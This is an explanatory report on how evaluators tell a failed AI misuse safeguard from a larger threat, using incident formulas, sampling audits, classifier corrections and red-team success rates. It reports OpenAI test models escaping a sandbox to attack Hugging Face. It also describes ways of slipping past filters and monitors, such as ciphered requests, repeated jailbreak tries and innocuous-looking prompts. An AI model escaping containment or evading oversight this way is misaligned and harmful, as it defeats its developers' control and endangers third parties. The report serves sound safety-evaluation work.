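# Telling a Failed Safeguard from a Larger Threat in Deployed AI Systems

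## Why an incident count alone cannot show that a safeguard failed

Companies that offer AI systems to the public use safeguards to prevent or limit harm, such as filters that block dangerous requests, monitors that track what the system does, and staged releases that give a small group access first. Some harm occurs anyway, and an evaluator working for the company, an outside auditor or a government then has to find out why. The safeguard may have worked less well than people believed, the threat may have been larger than they assumed, or both. The right response depends on the cause, which the evaluator cannot determine from the number of incidents alone.

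Informed people can disagree about whether an incident reflects a failed safeguard or a larger threat, as they did over a break-in in July 2026. During internal tests of hacking ability, models built by OpenAI escaped a sandbox (an isolated computing environment) and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's technical report gave grounds for both explanations. The company had switched off certain safeguards so that the tests would reveal the models' full capabilities, and it also concluded that rising capabilities have implications for its threat model (its assumptions about who or what might attack, and how). The security engineer Marius Horatau, in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story* (2026), blamed the design of the sandbox, which let every agent reach a shared component with network access. Experts interviewed by Booth for *How OpenAI Lost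 Control of an AI Model* (2026) saw a combination of gaps in safety, security, monitoring and alignment. The models were under test, not in public use, but the same dispute arises when a deployed system does harm.

### What failure means

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests advanced models and their protections. AISI's *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* defines misuse safeguards as technical interventions that prevent users from eliciting harmful information or actions. In a weak sense, then, a misuse filter fails whenever a user obtains something it should have withheld. But if a developer says its filter stops 98% of harmful requests, we should expect 2% to get through. In the stronger sense, which matters to an evaluator, the filter fails when it stops a smaller share of them than its developer claimed.

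According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), monitoring is meant both to stop an AI agent before it causes harm and to let people understand afterwards what happened. An alarm that sounds an hour after data is stolen fails at the first purpose, though the record of what happened may be excellent.

A staged release fails when outsiders get in, or when the provider widens access before noticing a problem that the early stage should have exposed. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic limited its Mythos Preview model to about 40 companies. A handful of people in a private online forum gained access on the day of the announcement, according to a report cited in The Standard's *Anthropics Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users*. Anthropic said it was investigating whether they had come in through an outside vendor. The same report said the group had not used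 the model for cyberattacks. If that is right, the access restriction failed even though the count of cyberattacks stayed at zero.

### Terms and the basic formula

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Attempt | One effort by a user, or by an AI agent, to do something the safeguard is there to stop |
| Threat severity | The number of attempts, their chance of success with no safeguard, and the harm done by each success |
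| Safeguard efficacy | Of the attempts that would otherwise have succeeded, the share that the safeguard stops |
| Incident | An attempt that succeeds despite the safeguard; a known incident is one that somebody has detected |
| Red team | People or programs that attack a system on its owner's behalf in order to test it |
| Attack success rate | The fraction of test attacks that, in the graders' judgment, produced the forbidden result |
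| Attacker mix | The proportions of attackers of different skill and resources among those making attempts |
| Counterfactual baseline | What would have happened without the safeguard, or without the AI system |
| Uplift | How much more an attacker can do with the AI system than with the other tools available |
| Holdout | A small random share of users or content from which the provider deliberately withholds a safeguard, for comparison |
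| Shadow mode | Running a safeguard so that it records what it would have blocked but blocks nothing |
| Identification | Having enough information, in principle, to determine a quantity from the data |

Three of these quantities give the expected number of incidents over some period:

**Expected incidents = A × q × (1 − e)**

Here A is the number of attempts, q is the chance that an attempt would succeed with no safeguard, and e is the safeguard's efficacy. The leak rate, (1 − e), is the share of otherwise successful attempts that get through. The expected total harm is A × q × (1 − e) × h, where h is the average harm per success.

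The formula adapts a standard one from risk analysis. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the yearly number of attack attempts by their probability of success and the harm per success. It has no separate term for a filter, so the formula here writes the probability of success as q × (1 − e), where q is the probability without the filter and e is the share of successes the filter prevents. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) also splits the number of attempts, A, into the number of attackers and the attempts each one makes per year.

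The evaluator must first decide what counts as one attempt. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025), Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues count an attempt only when a novice spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. A company that counts each request as an attempt will record a far larger A and a far smaller q for the same people. Either unit works if the evaluator uses it throughout.

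A staged release raises a similar question about counting, because people without access make no attempts. An evaluator can treat the restriction as lowering A, or can estimate how many attempts those people would have made and count them as stopped by the restriction. Anterola and colleagues use a separate multiplier, which is 1 for a model that anyone can reach through a public interface and below 1 for a model with restricted access.

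### Ten incidents forecast, forty observed

Suppose a developer forecasts 1,000 attempts in a month, half of which would succeed with no filter, and estimates that its filter blocks 98% of those. The developer would expect 1,000 × 0.5 × 0.02 = 10 incidents that month, but 40 occur.

Bad luck is a poor explanation. If incidents occur independently of one another, the chance of seeing 40 or more when the true expectation is 10 is below one in a trillion. Real incidents do cluster, since one evasion method can spread to dozens of users overnight, so the true odds are less extreme. Still, something in the forecast was probably wrong. Several different errors would produce the same 40:

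| What happened | A | q | e | Would succeed with no filter | Stopped | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | 1,000 | 0.5 | 0.98 | 500 | 490 | 10 |
| More attempts | 4,000 | 0.5 | 0.98 | 2,000 | 1,960 | 40 |
| Weaker filter | 1,000 | 0.5 | 0.92 | 500 | 460 | 40 |
| Some of each | 2,000 | 0.5 | 0.96 | 1,000 | 960 | 40 |
| More attempts, each likelier to succeed | 2,000 | 1.0 | 0.98 | 2,000 | 1,960 | 40 |

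When q is 0.5, every combination of A and e for which A × (1 − e) equals 80 predicts exactly 40 incidents. A count of 40 fits all of these combinations equally well, so an evaluator can favor one only from other evidence or prior beliefs.

A filter's rating can also mislead because a small drop in efficacy can multiply incidents. If efficacy falls from 98% to 92%, the leak rate rises from 2% to 8%, and incidents quadruple if A stays the same. When efficacy is high, small errors in e therefore matter as much as very large errors in A.

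A large error in the threat forecast is plausible, because such forecasts are imprecise. When Murray and colleagues asked nine cybersecurity experts how much AI would help attackers, the estimates of quantities (the number of attackers, their attempts, the damage) varied much more than the estimates of probabilities of success. Anterola and colleagues take their baseline from an estimate that puts worldwide cybercrime damage at about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Given a tenfold range like that, a fourfold error in the forecast of A would be unremarkable, but this doesn't show that the filter held.

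The two simplest explanations call for different remedies. If the filter's efficacy has fallen to 92%, engineers should find the flaw and retrain the filter to restore the 98% that the developer promised. If attempts have risen to 4,000, the filter still performs as rated, but that rating is no longer enough. To get back to 20 incidents, the developer would need to raise efficacy to 99.5% or reduce attempts through identity checks, account bans or narrower access. Restricting access would also lower the count if the filter had weakened, since 250 attempts at a leak rate of 8% give 20 incidents, but it would leave the flaw in place and burden legitimate users.

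Total harm is even more ambiguous than an incident count because it also depends on the loss per incident. At an assumed $50,000 each, 40 incidents cost $2 million. Ten incidents at $200,000 each cost the same, and that could happen without any change in the number of attempts or the filter.

### The identification problem

Statisticians call this a failure of identification. The data give only one equation, 40 = A × q × (1 − e), with three unknowns. More incidents of the same kind would let us estimate the product more precisely but would leave A, q and e as uncertain as before.

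Counting attempts as well as incidents can help. Suppose investigators establish, after correcting for undetected attempts, that there were 4,000 attempts and 40 incidents. Then q × (1 − e) is 0.01, which matches the forecast (0.5 × 0.02). If q, the share of attempts that would succeed with no safeguard, is still 0.5, the filter is working as its developer said and the threat has grown. If investigators had instead found 1,000 attempts, the product would be 0.04, and with q still at 0.5 the leak rate, 1 − e, would be 8%. But if q were only 0.25, 40 incidents in 4,000 attempts would imply a leak rate of 4%, twice the rated figure. Separating q from e therefore requires evidence about what happens with no safeguard.

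The other way is to find a case where one factor changes and the others stay the same. Suppose the developer installs a new filter and incidents fall from 40 a month to 10, with the same attackers trying the same things. A and q cancel out of the comparison, and the ratio of incidents equals the ratio of leak rates, so the new filter leaks a quarter as much as the old one. This comparison gives the relative improvement but not the leak rate itself, which may have gone from 8% to 2% or from 2% to 0.5%. In practice, it is difficult to keep the other factors constant, because attackers notice new filters and may change what they try. A filter's efficacy is also an average over whoever is attacking, so a change in the mix of attackers can lower it even if the filter stays the same.

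Real counts also depend on another unknown, the share of incidents that anyone detects and reports. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) names three things that raw counts confuse: the true rate of harm per unit of use, the amount of use, and how readily people notice and report incidents. In the paper's sample of 75 self-driving-car incidents, the average reporting delay was 170 days, so even the timing of a rise can mislead. Self-driving cars are a comparatively easy case because California requires companies to report collisions and publishes the miles driven, while chatbot misuse has no equivalent measure of use.

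Most figures cited in public debate are raw counts. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) quotes the Stanford AI Index, which recorded 149 AI incidents in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025, and interprets the rise as a widening gap between the pace of deployment and the capacity to assure safety. That may be true, but the count would also rise if safeguards stayed the same while the number of users grew. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) finds that usage is rising substantially faster than incidents, which is evidence against such a gap. However, its incident index combines harms that happened with misuse that companies caught and stopped, so more bans raise the index even when they are a sign that a safeguard is working.

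A more carefully built registry has the same limit. In *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), Kumar, HN and colleagues collected 487 public records of failures and vulnerabilities in AI agents, and they state that none of the paper's counts estimates how often failures occur or how well controls work. Safeguards that hold seldom make the news, and for 390 of the 487 records, the sources did not include how the controls had performed. The totals also depend on the mix of sources. Researchers' demonstrations and vulnerability disclosures supplied 285 of the records, and only 5 of those involved actual harm, compared with 179 of the remaining 202. If security researchers published more findings in a given year, the number of records would therefore rise with hardly any change in the harm done.

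### When few incidents occur

The opposite mistake attracts less attention because nobody investigates a month with few incidents. Suppose the developer forecast 10 incidents and only 2 occur. The filter may be better than its rating, since 1,000 attempts at an efficacy of 99.6% give 2 incidents. Or the filter may be exactly as good as rated, and there were only 200 attempts. There could even have been just 25 attempts, with the filter stopping only 84% of those that would have succeeded (25 × 0.5 × 0.16 = 2). In that last case, the filter misses eight times as large a share of attempts as the developer believes, even though there were fewer incidents than forecast.

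In their scheme for classifying harms by stage, Abraham and colleagues label the earliest stage "No Evidenced Occurrence" and describe it as "absence of evidence", not "evidence of absence". People who misuse AI systems also try to hide it. Goldstein and Sastry, in *The PPOu Framework* (2024), treat this as a selection effect, since investigators see the misuse that people failed to conceal. Expectations about the threat are a weak substitute for observation. Goldstein and Sastry recall that in the 1980s US government analysts feared the Soviets would break into American networks if the source code for encryption became public, but the threat that emerged was criminals using encryption to escape detection.

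A low incident count soon after release is especially poor evidence about later months. According to AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, new methods of evasion appear after release and more people try them. The safeguard then stops a smaller share of attempts while the number of attempts rises. If the number of attempts and the share that get through both double, incidents quadruple.

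### Stating in advance what a safeguard must achieve

An evaluator can separate the explanations much more easily if the developer wrote down its assumptions before the harm occurred. The current framework for doing so is a set of five principles that AISI published in February 2025; AISI lists no successor among its research posts up to November 2026. As summarized in AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, they form a sequence of steps for the developer:

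1. State the requirement. A usage policy that forbids cyberattacks becomes a demand that safeguards must prevent users from carrying them out with the model. AISI advises naming the threat actors and any assumptions.
2. Describe the planned safeguards. System safeguards stop people who have access from obtaining harmful behavior, access safeguards keep threat actors out, and maintenance safeguards keep the other measures effective over time.
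3. Document the evidence that these suffice, including red-team results and tests on existing datasets, with third parties gathering or reviewing some of it.
4. Plan regular reassessment, since protection that is adequate at release can decay as new evasion methods develop.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan together justify the claim that the safeguards meet the requirement and will go on meeting it.

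An evaluator facing 40 incidents first needs a requirement specific enough to test. "The filter must prevent misuse" gives nothing to check, and any incident would breach it. A better requirement would say that the filter must stop 98% of otherwise successful attempts by novices, assuming about 1,000 attempts a month. The evaluator can then test the claim about the safeguard and the claim about the threat separately.

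Clymer and colleagues set out the full assumptions behind a safety argument for an imaginary AI assistant. The developer in their example promises to keep expected harm below a set threshold. The argument assumes, among other things, that the test requests resemble what real users would ask and that the red team is on average more competent than individual novice attackers. If skilled professionals then caused harm, the developer's estimate for novices could still be correct, and the error would be in the assumption about who would attack.

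AISI's principles do not prescribe how to measure efficacy, and GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* finds no accepted way to judge whether such safeguards are effective or to compare them across models. It also finds that most current evaluations focus on model-level protections instead of covering every layer, including access controls and monitoring after release. A published efficacy of 98% may therefore describe only the model's own defenses, while the incident count depends on every layer between the attacker and the harm.

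## Measuring how much misuse is attempted

Knowing how many times people attempted misuse would make it much easier for an evaluator to decide whether 40 incidents came from a weaker filter or a larger threat. But the main record of attempts usually comes from the safeguard itself. A misuse filter logs the requests it blocks, and the company's analysts add these up to estimate how much misuse people attempt. When the filter fails to recognize a misuse request, the log has no entry for it, so the estimate is too low. The count of failures is also too low unless somebody finds the request another way.

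Suppose that in a normal month 500 attempts would succeed without a filter. The filter blocks 490, and a monitor that rereads conversations overnight finds the 10 that got through. The next month, the people behind 100 of the attempts start writing in a cipher that neither the filter nor the monitor can decode. All 100 succeed, while the filter still blocks 98% of the other 400.

| | Before the cipher | After, as recorded | After, in fact |
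|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts that would succeed with no filter | 500 | 400 | 500 |
| Blocked | 490 | 392 | 392 |
| Incidents | 10 | 8 | 108 |
| Efficacy | 98% | 98% | 78.4% |

Incidents have risen almost elevenfold, but according to the company's records, attempts and incidents have both fallen by 20% and the filter is performing exactly as rated. The records would look the same if a fifth of the attackers had moved to another company's model.

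### The ratio of blocked to successful attempts

A simple check is to divide the attempts that the filter blocked by those that succeeded. Of the A × q attempts that would succeed with no filter, the filter blocks A × q × e and lets through A × q × (1 − e). A and q cancel out:

**Blocked ÷ successful = e / (1 − e)**

In the running example of 40 incidents, the ratio of blocked attempts to incidents is 1,960 ÷ 40 = 49 if attempts have quadrupled, the same as in the forecast. If efficacy has dropped to 92%, the ratio is 460 ÷ 40 = 11.5. These values are far enough apart that small counting errors would not hide the difference.

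Large errors are common, however, because blocks are much easier to count than successes. If investigators discover only a share d of the successes, the recorded ratio of blocks to successes becomes e / (d × (1 − e)). At an efficacy of 92%, with a quarter of the successes discovered, the company records 460 blocks and 10 incidents, a ratio of 46. An evaluator who assumed that ratio was accurate would infer an efficacy of 97.9%. The 10 known incidents would also match the original forecast, so nobody would have a reason to look further.

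The blocked count is also unreliable because a filter blocks some attempts that would have failed anyway, and the log doesn't mark which ones those are. If the filter blocks 98% of all 1,000 attempts in the forecast, the log holds 980 blocks and the ratio is 98, not 49. The formula is then e / (q × (1 − e)), so an influx of clumsy attackers, who lower q, raises the ratio even if the filter is no better than before. Retries also distort the count. If someone rephrases a request 20 times and gets an answer on the last try, they add 19 blocks and one success, which looks like 95% efficacy even though they got what they wanted.

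### Auditing a random sample

Evaluators can estimate the rate of misuse without relying on the filter by having people read a random sample of all conversations, including those the filter passed. Conversations that the filter wrongly passed are as likely to be sampled as any others. If x of the n sampled conversations contain misuse, the estimated rate is p = x / n, with a standard error of √(p(1 − p) / n). Multiplying p by the total number of conversations gives the estimated number that contain misuse.

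When misuse is rare, such audits require reviewing many conversations. If 1 conversation in 10,000 contains misuse, a sample of 10,000 contains one case on average and has a 37% chance of containing none. A sample of a million would contain about 100 cases, usually between 80 and 120. If reviewers find no misuse in n conversations, the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval for the misuse rate is about 3 / n. After 10,000 clean conversations, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000.

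Reviewers can save time by reading a larger share of the conversations that the filter scored as suspicious, then weighting each case they find by the inverse of its chance of selection. Say the filter passed 10 million conversations, 100,000 of them with fairly suspicious scores. Reviewers read one in ten of the suspicious conversations and find 3 cases of misuse, each counted as 10. They read one in a hundred of the remaining 9.9 million and find none. The best estimate is 30 cases in total, but the upper limit for the low-scoring group alone is 3 / 99,000 × 9,900,000 = 300. Misuse that the filter cannot recognize falls in this group because it gets low scores. Reading fewer low-scoring conversations saves time but weakens the audit where the company most needs an independent check.

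Reviewers also need context to recognize misuse. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes malware called HONESTCUE that sends Google's Gemini model a fixed prompt requesting code and then runs the reply. The group judged that the prompt was unlikely to seem malicious on its own. In another case, the China-based hacking group APT31 posed as a security researcher trying out a tool. A reviewer reading single messages could easily miss both. Sampling an account's activity over several weeks would reveal more, but it takes longer and intrudes further on users' privacy.

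Reviewers disagree even when they have context. In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), clinicians judging whether the model had responded well to distressed users agreed 71–77% of the time. When misuse is rare, even a small error rate can produce more false cases than real ones. If 1 conversation in 10,000 contains misuse and reviewers wrongly flag 1 in 1,000 harmless ones, they will report about ten false cases for every real one.

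### Correcting for an imperfect classifier

Few companies can have people read a million conversations, so they use a classifier, a model that sorts conversations into misuse and everything else. Its sensitivity (Se) is the share of real misuse that it flags, and its specificity (Sp) is the share of innocent conversations that it correctly leaves alone. If p is the true rate of misuse, the share of conversations flagged is f = Se × p + (1 − Sp) × (1 − p). Solving for p gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which two epidemiologists devised for disease screening:

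**p = (f + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)**

Take a classifier with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.999, and 10 million conversations of which 1 in 10,000 contains misuse:

| | Misuse | Innocent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 1,000 | 9,999,000 | 10,000,000 |
| Flagged | 900 | 9,999 | 10,899 |

Only about one flag in twelve is actual misuse. A company that reported all its flags as misuse would overstate the problem elevenfold. OpenAI compares the difficulty to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. The correction gives the true rate: (0.0010899 − 0.001) / 0.899 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000.

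The estimate is fragile because it depends on the difference between two nearly equal numbers. If the company believes specificity is 0.9991 when it is 0.999, the estimate more than doubles, to 2.1 in 10,000. If the company believes it is 0.9989, the estimate is negative. Measuring specificity to within 0.0001 takes roughly 400,000 conversations the company knows are innocent.

Having people check a random sample of the flags is often easier. If they find that 8.3% are true, the company can infer that about 900 of all the flags are true and divide by the sensitivity, 0.9, to estimate 1,000 cases. This calculation doesn't use specificity.

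The corrected estimate will still be wrong if a blind spot lowers the classifier's sensitivity and the company doesn't notice. Suppose a new way of disguising requests halves sensitivity from 0.9 to 0.45. The classifier now flags 450 of the 1,000 real cases, but total flags fall only from 10,899 to 10,449, a 4% drop that could pass for ordinary variation. If the company still assumes a sensitivity of 0.9, it will estimate 500 cases and conclude that misuse has halved. Testing the classifier on old examples wouldn't reveal the error, since none of them use the new disguise. A random audit could, if it were large enough to contain a reasonable number of real cases.

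### Estimating what two detectors both missed

Another method uses the overlap between two detectors to estimate how much misuse both missed. Ecologists call it capture–recapture. To estimate the number of fish in a pond, they catch and mark some, release them, and see what share of a later catch carries the mark.

Suppose a classifier finds 200 confirmed attempts in a month, and investigators working from victims' reports find 150, with 60 attempts on both lists. The classifier found 60 of the investigators' 150 cases, or 40%. If it also found 40% of all attempts, its 200 cases imply a total of 500. In general, with n₁ and n₂ cases on the two lists and m in common:

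**Estimated total = n₁ × n₂ / m = 200 × 150 / 60 = 500**

The two lists together contain 290 different attempts, so about 210 escaped both.

The formula assumes that an attempt on one list is no more likely than any other attempt to be on the other list. This assumption fails when the detectors tend to catch and miss the same attempts. If there were 1,000 attempts and the lists were independent, we would expect 200 × 150 / 1,000 = 30 attempts to be on both. If both detectors mostly catch the same crude, obvious attempts and the lists share 60, the estimate is 200 × 150 / 60 = 500, half the true number. The same underestimate occurs if 500 of the attempts are in a language that neither detector covers, because those attempts appear on neither list.

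Other violations push the estimate up. Detectors that specialize in different kinds of misuse will have too few cases in common, and an overlap of 20 would give an estimate of 1,500. False alarms also raise it. If 50 of the classifier's 200 cases were not misuse, and none of those 50 were on the investigators' list, the correct calculation would be 150 × 150 / 60 = 375. A third detector can help a statistician test whether two lists overlap more than they should, but attempts that no detector can recognize still won't appear on any list.

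The best pairs of detectors therefore use different kinds of evidence. In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group drew on both Gemini and the work of Mandiant, a Google business that investigates break-ins at other organizations. The group's February report had described a case that appeared in both kinds of evidence. A hacker it calls UNC6418 used Gemini to look for account credentials and email addresses, and soon afterwards the group saw the same accounts targeted in a phishing campaign. If Google counted all such matches, as well as the cases found only in Gemini's logs or only in the field, it could make a rough capture–recapture estimate.

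Security researchers already have some of the data for a similar comparison. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports attacks on "canaries", real vulnerable machines that the security firm VulnCheck monitors. In the first half of 2026, attackers used 61 newly exploited software flaws against them. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, had 12 of the 61 in its catalog of exploited flaws. If the canaries drew a representative sample, the catalog would cover about a fifth of the flaws that attackers were exploiting. But canaries mostly attract attackers who scan the internet widely, and widely attacked flaws may also be more likely to reach CISA's catalog. In that case, the true coverage would be lower.

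### What AI companies have reported

No published figure on AI misuse includes all attempts. The largest detailed set is in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), which covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It records 13,873 observations of the techniques these users used, classified under MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalog of attack methods. That is about 17 per account, so the total measures the variety of activity and not the number of separate attacks.

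Anthropic's automated safeguards or investigators had to notice an account, and the company had to ban it, before it could be among the 832. The researchers then kept only accounts with enough detail to map the techniques. The sample therefore excludes attackers who escaped notice and those whom Anthropic banned early, before much had happened.

The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first half of the period to 56.1% in the second. Guru and colleagues interpret this mainly as a change in the threat, but acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. If the real mix of attackers stayed the same, Anthropic would need to have become about 2.5 times better at finding and documenting higher-risk accounts, relative to low-risk ones, to produce the whole rise. That is a large change, but possible for a company that was improving its tools for finding serious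 attackers.

Users also used the model less to develop malware and more to explore networks they had already entered, which supports the view that the threat itself grew. However, this evidence comes from the same selected accounts, and Anthropic's safety classifiers supply part of the risk score. The scores also do not measure how many attacks worked, since Guru and colleagues describe them as measures of how concerning a case is, not predictions of success. They therefore offer some evidence about the mix of attackers but almost none about A or e.

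Google's reports rely more on case studies, many of them about state-backed groups that its analysts already track. Google Threat Intelligence Group wrote in February 2026 that it had disrupted several campaigns because of the attackers' security lapses, so more careful attackers are probably underrepresented in these cases. One of the few large numbers Google gives is the over 100,000 prompts it identified in an effort to copy Gemini's reasoning ability by collecting its answers in bulk. An analyst could count that effort in the formula as one attempt or as over 100,000.

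In February, Google Threat Intelligence Group had not seen state-backed hackers or propagandists achieve any breakthrough with AI. In the title of its November update, the group announced that "agentic" activity, meaning attacks by AI systems that act with some independence, had crossed "a significant threshold". That is good reason to think the kind of threat has become more serious, but it doesn't measure how many attempts there were or how many Google stopped.

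OpenAI came closest to reporting how often risky situations arise separately from how often its system handles them badly, in its October 2025 figures on users in distress. These conversations are not misuse, but they pose the same measurement problem. The company estimated how common they were and how much an update to its GPT-5 model had reduced responses that fell short of its guidelines.

| Possible sign in the conversation | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Fall in the rate of substandard responses |
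|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 65% |
| Suicidal thoughts or plans | 0.15% | 0.05% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance on the AI | 0.15% | 0.03% | about 80% |

An evaluator who has both kinds of figure can work out how a change in either would affect the number of substandard responses. After a 65% fall, the rate of substandard responses is 0.35 times what it was. If the number of conversations about suicide then doubled, users would receive 2 × 0.35 = 0.7 times as many substandard responses as before. If it tripled, they would receive 1.05 times as many, and total harm could rise even though the safeguard had improved greatly.

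The estimates of prevalence are less certain than the table suggests. A classifier with a specificity of 0.999 would flag 0.1% of users even if none had symptoms, which is more than the 0.07% that OpenAI estimated for psychosis or mania. An estimate that low requires a more specific classifier or some correction for false alarms, and the company's post does not give the error rates. For suicide, the share of messages includes implicit signs while the share of users counts only explicit ones, so the two aren't directly comparable. OpenAI warned that the estimates may change materially as its definitions and methods develop, so a later rise could reflect either a new definition or more people in distress.

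### Separating volume from rate

Software vulnerabilities have a longer record, which shows the difference between volume and rate. Researchers give each publicly recorded flaw an identifier called a CVE, and several organizations track which flaws attackers exploit. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that VulnCheck had counted 100,222 CVEs for 2026 by November 13, while another tracker counted 48,150 for all of 2025. *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (Loupia, 2026) reports that VulnCheck attributes most of the new discoveries to researchers using AI.

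The number of recorded flaws had thus more than doubled. The share that attackers exploited stayed near 1.4% during 2026, with 1,363 exploited flaws by mid-November, so the surge in discoveries did not make a typical flaw more likely to be attacked. But because the total grew, the number of exploited flaws grew too, and defenders had more of them to deal with.

The share was steady only within 2026. Garrity puts it at 2.7% in the second half of 2023. Between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, the number of newly exploited flaws rose by 10% and the number of published ones by 45%. Dividing 1.10 by 1.45 gives 0.76, so the share fell by about a quarter in six months while the number of exploited flaws increased. Someone judging whether the situation was improving would therefore reach opposite conclusions from the percentage and the count.

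A fall in the share of published flaws that are exploited doesn't prove that defenders are doing better either, because the number of published flaws depends partly on who is allowed to publish them. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of vulnerabilities, displays published and exploited flaws side by side but does not calculate a ratio. Its stated reason is that more organizations can now issue CVEs, which increases the published count but not the exploited one. For example, after the Linux project gained the right to issue CVEs in February 2024, it began assigning them to thousands of bug fixes (Epoch AI, 2026). Similarly, if developers lower a misuse filter's threshold for flagging, the log fills with trivial cases, and the share of recorded attempts that succeed falls without any improvement in protection.

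The count of exploited flaws also depends on which organization does the counting. Google's analysts found 141 exploited vulnerabilities in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025, a rise of about two-thirds in the monthly average (Greig, 2026, *Google*). VulnCheck listed 495 in the first six months of 2026, only 10% more than in the previous half-year. The two organizations use different sources, definitions and periods, so neither count can be used to check the other. An evaluator who took last year's count from one and this year's from the other could mistake the difference between them for a trend.

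The exploited share of recent flaws also looks low at first because attackers have had less time to use them. Attackers often exploit a flaw months after its publication, and in the first half of 2026 the median wait until VulnCheck listed a flaw as exploited was 80 days. Garrity corrects for this by counting only flaws that attackers exploited within 31 days of publication. There were about 200 in the first half of 2026, compared with 196 in 2024 and 194 in 2025. Early exploitation therefore hardly changed while the number of published flaws rose sharply, although exploitation may still catch up later.

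A company can treat misuse in the same way. If it counts only incidents discovered within 31 days of the attempt, it can compare last month with the same month a year earlier, provided it looked equally hard for incidents both times. Without that limit, the latest month will nearly always seem safer than it was, because investigators have not yet found all of its incidents.

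## What red-team success rates say about a safeguard in use

Even a company that counted every attempt would need to separate q, the chance that an attempt succeeds with no safeguard, from e, the safeguard's efficacy. A red team can measure both because it knows how many attacks it made and can repeat them with the safeguard switched off. Red teams usually report an attack success rate, the fraction of test attacks that a judge counts as successful. The main weakness of this rate is that the company chose the attackers, and real attackers may be more skilled, less skilled or more patient.

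### How testers produce a success rate

Testers choose the goals, usually a list of questions that the system should refuse to answer. They also choose the attackers (contractors, members of the public competing for prizes, or software) and how many tries to allow for each goal. A judge, often another AI model, then decides whether each response counts as a success.

Suppose a red team makes 1,000 attacks with the filter off and 500 succeed. It repeats them with the filter on and 10 succeed. The success rate without the filter, 50%, estimates q, and the rate with it, 1%, estimates q × (1 − e). Dividing one by the other gives the leak rate, so:

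**Efficacy = 1 − (success rate with the safeguard / success rate without it) = 1 − 0.01 / 0.5 = 98%**

If a developer publishes only the 1% success rate with the filter on, readers can't calculate the filter's efficacy, e. If only 2% of the attacks had worked with the filter off, the same 1% would mean an efficacy of 50%.

The 98% also applies only to attacks like those 1,000. In the earlier cipher example, a red team that repeated its old attacks would still have measured 98% after the filter's true efficacy had fallen.

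The tested system must also match the one that people use. *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (2026) finds that at least one safety filter could detect nearly every jailbreak it evaluated (a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards). Studies that attack a model without its filters may therefore overstate how well jailbreaks work in practice. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) cites OpenAI's preliminary tests of how readily a model compromises computers outside its assigned task. The measured tendency could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with its production instructions and harness, the software that connects it to tools. That figure comes from the developer and applies to one evaluation, but it shows how much a laboratory rate can differ from the rate in a product.

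### When two success rates can be compared

An evaluator who suspects that a filter has weakened will want to compare an old success rate with a new one. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) warn in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* that small datasets, inconsistent methods and unreliable judging can make fair comparison impossible. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) explain in *Comparison requires valid measurement* when a comparison is legitimate.

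A red-team success rate can be treated as an estimate of the probability that an attack will succeed under a particular threat model, much as a poll estimates how a country will vote. The threat model specifies which responses count as success, how often attackers pursue each goal, and the conditions they work under, such as their resources and information.

Two rates are comparable if they meet two conditions. The first, conceptual coherence, is that it would make sense to compare the underlying probabilities if we knew them exactly. A medical trial that compared two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one would fail this condition however many patients it enrolled. The second, measurement validity, is that each rate accurately measures the probability it is meant to estimate.

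#### Repeated tries

Success rates often can't be meaningfully compared when they come from different numbers of tries. Chouldechova and colleagues examine a study that reported a success rate of 89% for its own jailbreaking method and 31% for a rival. The 89% came from generating 392 responses to each question and submitting the most promising one to the judge, while the 31% came from generating only one response per question. If a single try works 1% of the time, the chance that at least one of 392 works is 1 − 0.99³⁹² = 98%, so the gap between 89% and 31% does not show which method is better.

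Chouldechova and colleagues also asked Llama 2, an older open model, 160 unmodified questions 50 times each. For 83% of the questions, at least one response counted as a success. The best of 17 jailbreaking methods in an earlier study had scored 88% on the same model, though with a different judge. Much of the success attributed to jailbreaking methods may therefore have come from repeated attempts.

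How much protection a developer's 98% block rate gives also depends on the number of tries. Suppose every request would succeed without the filter, and the filter has a 98% chance of stopping each one, independently of the others. Someone who tries 20 times has a 33% chance of getting through at least once (1 − 0.98²⁰), and someone who tries 100 times has an 87% chance. A filter that always misses one question in 50 and always stops the rest also averages 98% on single tries, so that average can't distinguish the two. But someone who tries one randomly chosen question 20 times has only a 2% chance of getting past the second filter.

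*Refusal Is Not Robustness* (2026) replaces the single success rate with a curve showing the probability of a harmful response at each attack budget. An evaluator could then look up one value for a casual user and another for someone willing to try thousands of times.

#### Imperfect judges

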